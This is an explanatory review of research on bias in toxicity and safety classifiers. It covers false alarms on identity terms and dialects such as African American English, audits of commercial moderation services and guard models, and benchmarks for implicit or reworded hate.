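Training rewards a model for matching the labels, so it learns to raise its score whenever "gay" appears. In a long comment about marriage law, the other words can offset that increase. "I am a gay man" has almost no other words to offset it, and it is also short, as toxic comments tend to be.

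In principle, the model could learn to use the words around an identity term to tell insults from plain descriptions, but the training data has few examples. At these frequencies, the 127,820 training comments include roughly 270 harmless ones with "gay" and about 50 of any kind with "lesbian".

### Measuring the bias and rebalancing the data

Ordinary test comments seldom mention these groups, so a classifier can do well on them and still have the problem. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote templates such as "I am [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]" and filled them with about 50 identity terms. This gave them 77,000 test phrases, half of them toxic. They summed up the differences between terms as follows:

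False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the phrases, and FPRₜ is the rate on phrases containing the term t. The sum is zero if the classifier makes false alarms equally often for every term. A classifier that flagged every phrase would also get zero, so a low sum doesn't mean the classifier is good. A matching formula covers false negatives.

To correct this, they added harmless examples: 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. This was enough to make the share of toxic examples for each term match the rest of the data at each text length. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages added, to test whether extra data alone would help. They trained each model ten times.

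| Training data | False positive difference | False negative difference | AUC on templates | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| With balancing passages | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The sums appear to cover all ten runs, because the sum for a single run with about 50 terms could not exceed 50. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 0.15 to 0.10. Balancing barely reduced accuracy and needed hardly any new labels, but more than two-thirds of the gap remained.

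The false positive difference depends on the threshold. AUC does not depend on a threshold, but calculating it separately for each group can miss the bias. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated classifier that gives inflated scores to comments containing the word "short". Its AUC is 0.93 among comments containing "short" and equally high among those containing "tall". But when the comments are mixed, some harmless "short" comments score higher than toxic "tall" ones, and the AUC drops to 0.79. Borkan and colleagues later developed threshold-free measures that compare score distributions across groups.

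### Swapping one word

Error rates for two groups can differ because the texts about one group are harder to judge. Comparing sentences that differ only in the group named rules out this explanation. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a toxicity model that scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, a gap due entirely to the last word.

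They call a classifier f counterfactually fair if, for every text x and every swapped version x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference the developer will accept. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the differences over all the swaps. Suppose the same model gave "Some people are Canadian" a score of 0.04, which is an invented figure.

| Sentence | Score | Differences from the other two | Average gap |
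|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.96 and 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Some people are Canadian | 0.04 | 0.94 and 0.02 | 0.48 |

The sentence about straight people has a gap of 0.49 even though its score is right. The gap shows that the scores are inconsistent, but identifying the wrong one requires a label.

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight." Garg and colleagues concentrated on harmless comments, where they expected fewer such cases.

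Two training methods reduced the gap in scores between sentences that differ only in an identity term, without harming accuracy. One replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder. This guarantees equal scores after a one-word swap, but the model can no longer distinguish "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". The other adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a swap changes the model's output. A simple word list can't handle pairs like "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where two words have to change together.

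### Five commercial services

Jigsaw published its own classifier's failure and ran a public competition on the problem. Hartmann and colleagues, in their history of Perspective, describe this as rare for a commercial provider. Companies selling moderation services therefore had years to fix the problem. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they had by sending more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. Apart from Perspective, which was trained on comments, the services are hard to assign to one family of classifier because their providers disclose little about how they built them.

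The table shows results on two of the four datasets. HateXplain contains short posts written by people, and many of the posts are openly abusive. ToxiGen contains statements written by GPT-3, and the hateful ones mostly avoid slurs.

| Service | HateXplain, harmless posts flagged | HateXplain, hateful posts missed | ToxiGen, harmless statements flagged | ToxiGen, hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
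| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google text moderation | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft Azure | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

OpenAI's 33% is probably a misprint. The accuracy and F1 reported for the same test both fit a figure of about 54%.

All five services flagged at least 40% of HateXplain's harmless posts. To see how much of this was due to group names, the researchers paired neutral terms for minority and majority groups, making 34 pairs, and swapped the terms in each pair in Dixon and colleagues' templates and in HateXplain posts. Terms for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label, while terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias overall.

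A swap test can detect bias only for the words it swaps. The researchers expected Google's service to show a large bias against Muslims because of its high false positive rates, but swapping in terms for Muslims had little effect. They suggest that related words such as "Islam", which were not swapped, may be responsible.

They also used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words to estimate how much each word contributes to a score. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" raised the scores of harmless texts that the services flagged, while words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful texts that the services missed.

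Two of the researchers then read 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, between 6% and 27% of the false alarms were neutral sentences that named a group. Another 6% to 9% were counter-speech, replies that oppose hate and often repeat some of its language. Up to 10% used reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection.

These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure what share of counter-speech a service flags. The readers also judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful, so some of the apparent errors come from wrong labels in the datasets.

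Among the misses, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the group by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name. One ToxiGen statement, which claims that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin, is plainly racist but names no race and contains no rude word. A classifier that relies on group names will tend to miss such a statement, just as it tends to flag harmless sentences that name a group. The lack of abusive words probably also contributes to these misses, but the audit doesn't separate the two causes.

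### Whether the bias carries over to machine text

ToxiGen's harmless statements are machine-written and about minority groups, yet Perspective flagged only 1% of them. It was still worse at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones for some groups than for others. Its pinned AUC, which measures this ranking on a mix of each group's texts and a general sample, was 0.73 for LGBTQIA+ people and 0.90 for women. Such a bias may cause few false alarms at a high threshold but many at a lower one.

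HateBench, the set of insults and compliments about 34 groups written by language models, shows a wider spread. Shen and colleagues found that Perspective's F1 on this text ranged from 0.667 for gay people to 0.933 for Christians. The order of some groups also reversed between human and machine text:

| Group | F1 on human posts | F1 on machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Bisexual | 0.847 | 0.751 |
| Lesbian | 0.836 | 0.675 |
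| Gay | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Straight | 0.757 | 0.834 |

A fairness check on human posts would therefore have misidentified the groups for which Perspective classifies machine text worst. But F1 doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses, and each group has only about 230 machine samples on average. Many of the harmless samples also contain swearing that the jailbreak prompts required. Perspective may score text higher when it contains both a group's name and a swearword than when it contains only one of them.

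Shen and colleagues also replaced words one at a time in 1,000 samples and measured how much the score changed. "Gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and TweetHate. "Lesbian", "whites" and "asians" also ranked high, as did insults such as "inferior".

This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Under the study's definition, hate speech has to target someone because of who they are, so removing the group's name from a claim that its members are inferior should change the score. A name's influence is a fault only when it pushes a harmless text over the threshold, and the ranking doesn't separate harmless texts from hateful ones.

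In the 2026 replication by Becker and colleagues, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a precision of about 15%. One of the harmless texts begins "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". Every other classifier except BERT-HateXplain had the same problem with texts about gay people.

Becker and colleagues attribute this pattern to the thresholds they chose to maximize F1, because it disappeared when they reran the analysis on the original study's results. The thresholds may well have made the pattern worse, but each classifier used the same threshold for all groups. A low threshold would therefore cause more false alarms for texts about gay people only if harmless texts about them already scored higher than harmless texts about others. The bias would then be in the scores, and the threshold would determine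 how many false alarms it causes.

The counts also conflict with the replication's design, which yields only 486 machine outputs per group, including refusals. Perspective therefore can't have flagged 595 different outputs about gay people. The figures may come from the human comments that the study also tested, or may count some texts more than once. Until someone resolves this, the 15% is poor evidence about machine text.

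### Language models as moderators

General-purpose judges seem to have a different problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled 421 templates from HateCheck with the names of seven protected groups and had language models classify the results. The models appeared to raise more false alarms for some groups, but most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, and vanished when the sentences differed only in the group named.

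The models treated hate against women differently. They described a hostile sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group, but often described the same sentence about women as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual. One model did this in 22 of the 30 templates it missed, and a test that counted only false alarms would not have found these errors.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test because the same word can be friendly or hateful. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 social media posts containing slurs for Black people, gay people or women, with 100 posts for each slur. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and about 59% were reclaimed uses.

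Chance and Chang tested Perspective, four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, including three guard models. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the community's labels. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Overall, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the slur for Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04.

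WildGuard, a guard model, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur as harmful. It also flagged nearly all the hateful uses, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. But its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, and here it judged whether each post was a harmful request. The result shows that WildGuard is the wrong tool for moderating social media posts, and it may be weaker evidence of how the model handles slurs in a chat.

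The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. Some of the disagreement may reflect this missing information, since a reader who doesn't know who is speaking may reasonably hesitate over a slur.

For guard models that read a written policy, one possible remedy is to explain reclaimed language in the policy. Chance and Chang tried this with ShieldGemma, stating that such language was not a violation. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for hateful ones, and its F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They conclude that the scores shifted downward but did not separate the two kinds of use any better. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests a slight improvement, but not a useful one, since labelling every use as reclaimed would give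 an F1 of about 0.74.

Adding definitions helped the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. Gemma 2 changed more labels from wrong to right than from right to wrong for all three slurs. The audit also reports gains for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, along with written explanations of its decisions. The endpoint normally returns only scores, so it is unclear what those results measure.

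### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer who uses someone else's classifier usually can't retrain it. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) instead add a small second model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It takes 34 scores from three existing classifiers, including Detoxify, and produces new scores for hate, toxicity, sexual content and violence.

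The researchers first trained a baseline ensemble and measured its average score for each group, separately for safe and unsafe texts. They then used a language model to rewrite each training example to be about other groups, and trained a second ensemble that gave more weight to the groups the baseline had judged worst. The language model could change "My Muslim friend went to mosque" into a sentence about a Hindu friend and a temple, which a one-word swap can't do. They removed swaps that changed the meaning, such as turning a harmless request for a good LGBTQ+ bar into a request for a "straight bar", which might suggest a wish to exclude people.

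Their main measure is the variance of the scores within each set of swapped texts, averaged over all N sets:

ACV = (1/N) Σ Var(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is the list of scores for one text and its swapped versions. For hate, the second ensemble's ACV was 66.2% lower than the baseline's. Because variance is in squared units, the typical spread between scores was about 42% smaller.

The corrections lowered the hate score for a request for advice for someone coming out as gay from 0.50 to 0.02, and raised the score for a request to draft a letter threatening Latinos with violence from 0.11 to 0.94. The baseline's score of 0.50 for the harmless request also shows that the bias can affect requests to chatbots, at least when a system builds on older classifiers.

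The area under the precision-recall curve for hate fell by 1.8% on the original test set but rose by nearly 14% on the test set with swapped identities. The small loss is unsurprising, because group names may help to predict the labels in the original set, as "gay" did in the Wikipedia comments. In a stream where people mostly mention these groups harmlessly, losing that clue might not worsen the classifier's performance.

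The gain may be smaller on real traffic, though, because the researchers used the same methods to create the training and test examples. The ensemble also uses only the underlying classifiers' scores, so it has no unbiased signal if they all share a bias. If a provider updates one of the classifiers, the developer may have to train the ensemble again.

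## Dialect and regional language

Swapping group names can't reveal a bias against the way a group's members write. A sentence that names no group and insults nobody can still get a high toxicity score because of its dialect. Researchers have studied this mostly in African American English, which some of them call African American Language. It is a variety with its own grammar that many but not all Black Americans use.

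### The 2019 studies

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an equivalent phrase in African American English, at 95%.

To measure such errors, they trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. One had about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other had about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. They sorted the tweets by dialect using a language model built from 60 million tweets and US census data, which estimates how closely a tweet's wording matches the wording typical of different groups' neighbourhoods. "White-aligned" tweets are those closest to the wording typical of White neighbourhoods.

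| Training data | Label given by mistake | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier labeled nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive. The "neither" and "none" rows show the opposite error, where a classifier labeled a tweet as ordinary although annotators had put it in another category. This error was far more common for White-aligned tweets.

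Overall accuracy hid the problem. The first classifier was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and only 87.5% of the White-aligned ones. Both this accuracy and the 46.3% false positive rate can be true only if very few of the tweets in African American English had an inoffensive label. If s is their share, the false alarms among them can't exceed the total errors:

0.463 × s ≤ 1 − 0.943, so s ≤ 0.12

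Annotators must therefore have labelled at least 88% of these tweets offensive. The 46.3% false-alarm rate is based only on the small remainder, which they labelled inoffensive. If they wrongly labelled harmless dialect as offensive, the true rate is higher.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained simple word-counting classifiers on five sets of tweets. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly write in African American English and 14.5 million by users who mostly write in White-aligned English. The classifiers applied labels such as "offensive", "sexism" and "harassment" to the first group's tweets between 1.4 and 2.7 times as often. The one trained on a set of 25,000 tweets labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive and 6.5% of the second's. The only label that was less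 common in the first group was "racism" from the classifier trained on one dataset, which almost never used that label.

These aren't false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the millions of tweets for abuse. Davidson and colleagues also point out that the language model may recognise dialect partly by the words that the classifiers treat as abusive, which would exaggerate the gap. Sap and colleagues' results on tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their own race provide a partial check, because they don't depend on guessing anyone's dialect. On these tweets, the classifier trained on the smaller set gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for White authors. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects (38.7% against 18.5%), as would be expected if many of the African American authors were tweeting in mainstream English.

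### Where the bias comes from

Some of the bias against dialect comes from annotators who read it as rude. Sap and colleagues tested this by having three groups of crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Among tweets in African American English, the share rated as possibly offensive to someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second, and 30.1% in the third.

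So the labels depend on what annotators know about the writer. The experiment doesn't establish which labels are right, since about 75% of the workers were White and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Using activists as annotators may not remove the disparity between dialects either. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the datasets Davidson and colleagues used, but the classifier trained on it still marked tweets in African American English as sexist about twice as often as White-aligned ones.

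Words that are slurs in one variety and ordinary in another are a second source of these gaps. The clearest case is the n-word spelled with a final "a", which African Americans often use casually. It appeared in about 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and 0.15% of the White-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the word, most of the gaps shrank. The classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet set even labelled the White-aligned tweets as hate speech more often (64.5% against 57.8%), though it still labelled the African American English tweets as offensive more often. The remaining gaps may come from other features of the dialect or from other swearwords that the comparison didn't control for.

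The third source is a shortage of harmless examples. Researchers collected many of these tweets by searching for words from lists of hateful terms. Some of those words are common in African American English, so the searches returned many tweets in the dialect, but mostly ones containing words that annotators tend to mark as offensive. The searches missed ordinary remarks about work or the weather because they contain no search terms. The dialect then misleads a classifier in the same way the word "gay" does.

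### Dialect loss in training data

A developer who uses such a classifier to clean a language model's training text will delete any text it wrongly flags. A filter with the error rates of Sap and colleagues' second classifier would remove 26% of non-abusive tweets in African American English and 4.5% of non-abusive White-aligned tweets.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss in 12 large collections of training text. Documents in African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of each collection, excluding one that its makers had restricted to educational material. One collection, C4, exists both with and without a filter that removes any page containing a word from a block list. The filter cut the number of documents in African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole collection shrank by less than 8%.

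The block list is a plain list of words, so the researchers also tested 16 automated filters that screen text for language, toxicity or quality. On web documents, 13 of them gave lower average scores to African American English than to White Mainstream English, which makes them more likely to delete African American English text. The study doesn't report how many documents each filter would delete at a given threshold.

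Some of the text that the filters rejected may also not have been dialect. The researchers found dialect documents with the same language model that the 2019 studies used on tweets, and it worked poorly on web pages. Annotators who speak African American English checked a sample from C4 and saw features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts that the model was at least 90% sure about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the documents in the filter test were similar, some of the filters were rightly rejecting junk. Deas and colleagues also think that the choice of websites may matter more than the filters, because natural conversation in the dialect is rarely available online.

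An earlier paper, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), measured how four methods for making a model's output less toxic affected GPT-2, an early language model. All four used labels from Civil Comments. The method closest to data filtering trained the model further on comments labelled non-toxic. Of the other three, one steered the model's writing with a classifier, one steered it with a second language model, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

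The researchers then measured perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, on harmless tweets in African American English and on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. Treatment raised perplexity on both, but much more on African American English. Perplexity was about three times as high on those tweets before treatment, and almost 400 times as high with the strongest setting of one steering method. Crowd workers also compared the treated models' continuations with those of the original GPT-2, and the treated models did worse on prompts in African American English. They were especially likely to change the subject.

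The 400-fold figure comes from an extreme setting that few developers would choose, and GPT-2 is much weaker than current models. The experiment also started with a model that was already trained, so it doesn't measure how much dialect a filter removes from training data. It does show that labels from comment sections can damage a model's handling of dialect even when no documents are filtered out.

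### Reward models

Developers also train language models with reward models, which score possible replies to a request as a stand-in for human preference. Mistakes in these scores train the language model to favor the wrong kind of reply, and the effect persists after training, whereas a safety classifier's mistake wrongly blocks or passes a single text.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. It used grammar and spelling rules to rewrite the requests and replies in African American Language, then checked how often each model still scored the preferred reply higher. All 17 did so less often than on the original text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?"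 but preferred a reply that gave the number when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

A mistake like that would teach a model to be less careful with dialect speakers. But in an earlier check of the spelling rules, speakers of the dialect rated the results only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness on average, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to awkward text.

A second test partly supports this explanation. On the rule-based rewrites, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher than African American Language. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the human-written texts were mostly tweets and the researchers had to score them without a preceding request. Still, the evidence that reward models penalize the dialect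 itself is weaker than the first test suggests.

### Guard models on regional language

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested several guard models on Mandarin as written in Taiwan. The 665 test texts, 133 of them harmful, came from chatbot requests and posts on a popular discussion board.

Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the harmful texts (43.6%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the 532 harmless ones (2.6%). One missed text is a question about how many years it will take for gay people to die out now that they can marry. Another contains a vulgar expression from Taiwanese Hokkien, spelled with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. About 69% of the misses were mock-innocent questions, which are common on the discussion board.

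That 69% is weaker evidence than it looks because posts from the board make up about 48% of the harmful texts in the full dataset, so questions in this style were probably also common among the texts that Llama Guard 3 caught. The benchmark contains only Taiwanese text, so it can't show how many of the same ideas the model would have missed in standard Mandarin or English. Llama Guard 3 also scored poorly on the English requests in ToxicChat.

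Qwen3Guard had a different problem. In strict mode, it wrongly flagged 21 harmless texts (3.9%), 18 of them about politics. In one, a user asked a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. Chu and colleagues consider this normal political discussion in Taiwan, but a moderator elsewhere in the Mandarin-speaking world might not. More examples of Taiwanese slang wouldn't fix these errors, which come from where the model draws the line on political subjects.

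All of these false positive rates may be too low. The harmless texts had all received low scores from Perspective and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, so the test leaves out many harmless texts that look suspicious. This also makes the results look better for TWGuard, a version of Llama Guard 3 that Chu and colleagues trained on 16,267 Taiwanese texts. TWGuard missed only 6% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones, but its training and test texts came from the same pool.

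*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) compares guard models on ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. These are separate languages, so the results don't show how guard models handle dialects of English. But every request also exists in English, which allows the comparison missing from the Taiwanese study. A language model wrote safe and unsafe requests about situations in particular African countries. A translation program then translated them into the local languages, and native speakers corrected the translations and labelled the requests.

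Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1 or lower on the African languages. About half of the set is unsafe, so random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mainly missed harmful requests, while the other guard models more often flagged harmless ones. The commercial general-purpose judges made fewer errors of both kinds. Models that were better at recognising unsafe requests often had larger drops in performance when the language changed from English, so a good English score is a poor predictor of a good score in Yorùbá.

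*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that classifiers both raise false alarms on dialect and miss harm in less common languages because they learn the vocabulary of harm instead of the behaviour. This explanation fits the Hokkien expression well, but not Qwen3Guard's political errors. Whether or not the explanation is right, the paper's advice that developers measure both kinds of error together holds, because a change that reduces one can increase the other.

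Many people also mix languages within a sentence. In interviews for *Think Outside the Data* (2025), researchers who work on harmful content in less common languages reported that models often misclassify mixed text, especially when its words or spelling suggest a non-Western ethnicity. These are impressions, not measured error rates. The evidence on Singlish, an English-based creole that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil, is more direct. *LionGuard* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on Singlish forum posts did better than general ones, and the classifier in *LionGuard 2* (2025) had higher F1 scores than commercial and open systems across 17 Singaporean and English datasets. We can't tell from F1 alone whether the general systems were missing harm or raising false alarms.

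### Dialect in requests to chatbots

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused less often when the user's instruction was in African American English or Singlish, which may seem to contradict the earlier results about false alarms. They gave each model 2,219 unfinished sentences on race, gender, religion and politics and asked for a short response. The request was written in standard English, in dialect, or in standard English with a statement such as "I'm Black Male". The statement increased refusals for Black users, while dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero.

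The refusals came from the models, which had learned during training when to decline, and not from a separate classifier. A classifier could flag a request that the model behind it would answer, so classifiers can flag too much while models refuse too little. In a chatbot with both parts, the filter could block a dialect speaker's harmless requests, while the model would be more likely to answer harmful requests that got past the filter.

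Dialect may not explain the lower number of refusals, because Haq and Saldías used one fixed instruction for each dialect and left the unfinished sentence in standard English. The instruction in African American English began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the standard version had no greeting and didn't ask for help. The greeting or the request for help might have made the models more willing to answer. Fewer refusals weren't necessarily worse, since the sentences came from Wikipedia and few called for a refusal. The answers to dialect prompts were closer to the original Wikipedia text, but also more negative in tone, particularly on politics and religion.

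Dialect probably reaches guard models mainly through users' requests. It can also arrive in quoted material, such as social media posts an agent reads or an interview a user wants summarised. Chatbots seldom write in dialect unless asked, and Mire and colleagues found that reward models score mainstream replies higher even when the request is in African American Language. Chatbots can write in dialect on request, though. In Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues' *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans judged African American English written by three language models to be about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and not mocking. Most of the 104 people surveyed for the same study preferred mainstream English in formal settings or wanted to choose for themselves. If chatbots offer that choice, filters on their replies will receive more dialect.

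The closest direct test, *Not Safe for All* (2026), examined how filters that screen requests to image generators handle five varieties of English: African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican. One filter flagged harmless requests in African American English too often, and another missed harmful ones. The direction of the error therefore depends on the filter, as it did with guard models on African languages.

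A search found no study that runs the same test on a chat guard model using African American English. The 2019 false positive rates can't substitute for one because they describe classifiers trained on tweets, and the results from Taiwan and Africa can't either. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) provides part of a suitable design. It rewrites statements from ToxiGen in different dialects and checks whether general-purpose judges label the versions consistently and agree with people. Testing a chat guard model would require many requests instead of statements, preferably written by speakers of the dialect. With only 100 harmless requests in each variety, false positive rates of 5% and 9% would differ by about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

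## Rewording and implicit hostility

People can express the same thought in a different dialect, paraphrase it, hint at it, quote it or change their tone, and a classifier that relies on particular words can label each version differently. Insulting words predict the labels of comments well, so a classifier can get most examples right without learning how negation or quotation marks change what those words mean.

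Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give a formal definition of the consistency one would want. For a text a₀ and a set A of rewordings with the same meaning,

label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)) for every aᵢ in A

where G is the classifier's score and the label is "safe" or "unsafe". A classifier that calls everything safe meets this condition perfectly, so a good test also needs texts with similar words and different meanings. The condition also covers only rewordings that people judge equivalent. If a rewording has removed the harm, the verdict ought to change.

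### Similar words, opposite meanings

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests made up of 3,728 short English sentences. To decide what to test, they read earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful statement. The other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". The researchers kept a sentence only if at least four of five annotators agreed with its intended label.

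They tested Perspective's identity attack score in December 2020, and two BERT classifiers trained on the sets of 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues used to study dialect. The table shows how often each was right.

| Test | Correct label | Perspective | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| Implicit insults, such as that a group belongs in a zoo | Hateful | 85.0% | 71.4% | 61.4% |
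| Denying something good, such as that a group's lives matter | Hateful | 96.4% | 85.0% | 60.7% |
| Denying something hateful, such as that a group deserves to die | Not hateful | 3.8% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 15.6% | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

Perspective flagged 96% of non-hateful sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" and 96% of hateful sentences denying that a group's lives matter, so its high score on the hateful ones doesn't show that it could handle negation. Hateful sentences make up 68.8% of the whole set, so a classifier that flagged everything would have that accuracy. Perspective's accuracy was 76.6%, and the BERT classifiers' were only 63.2% and 60.2%.

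A fourth system, the commercial filter SiftNinja, correctly passed 96.2% of the sentences denying something hateful. But it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences overall, so it passed nearly everything.

Perspective passed HateCheck's examples of harmless swearing but flagged many of HateBench's profane compliments to identity groups. This may be because HateCheck's examples are about things like forgotten keys rather than identity groups.

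Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The test sentences average fewer than nine words, and anyone can download and train on them. The Perspective figures also predate the model that Jigsaw described in 2022. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

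### Hostility without hostile words

ToxiGen, one of the datasets in the audit of commercial services, contains subtler statements than the claim that a group belongs in a zoo. To build it, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 example sentences about one of 13 groups, either neutral or subtly hostile, and had it write more of the same kind. Of the 274,186 statements, 98.2% contain no slurs or profanity. Each statement's label depends on whether its prompt used neutral or hostile examples, because people could check only a small part of the set.

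For 14,174 of the statements, the researchers steered GPT-3 towards text that HateBERT, a classifier trained on comments, would misjudge. People then rated 250 statements written from the same prompts with and without steering. They found 67.7% of the unsteered statements from hostile prompts toxic, but only 40.3% of the steered ones. Steering had made many statements less hostile, so a classifier was right to label those non-toxic. Even without steering, about a third of the "toxic" labels taken from the prompts may be wrong, though this estimate rests on only 62 hostile prompts. Miss rates based on these labels are therefore probably too high.

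*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests hostile arguments that comply with the wording of typical moderation policies. Each argument appeals to a widely shared value, such as safety, and makes a claim about a group, such as that it brings crime to a town. The reader must infer that the group harms the town and should be made to leave. The researchers extracted the hostile conclusions from 4,745 human-written posts and had language models argue for each one without stating it. Two further versions made the group, and then the hostility, less explicit.

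The table shows the average share of texts flagged. The last row covers a sample of 500 arguments in all three versions and shows the share in which most annotators could infer a hostile position.

| | Original posts | Arguments | Group less explicit | Hostility less explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 comment-trained classifiers | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| 3 guard models | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
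| 6 general-purpose judges | 89.8% | 61.0% | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| All 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |
| Hostile according to people | – | 85.0% | 76.0% | 64.0% |

A perfect classifier would flag only about 64% of the vaguest texts. The 12 systems caught at most 51%, 43% and 33% of the hostile texts in the three versions, assuming every text they flagged was truly hostile. Even these upper limits are well below the 77% for the original posts, so the drop is real, but smaller than in the raw figures.

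The way the benchmark was built also explains part of the poor detection. Su and colleagues discarded candidate arguments that an external safety filter rejected, so the remaining texts had already passed one automated check. Detection was worst for politics and social class, where hostile arguments look most like ordinary debate. A guard model that passes such a text may be applying its policy correctly.

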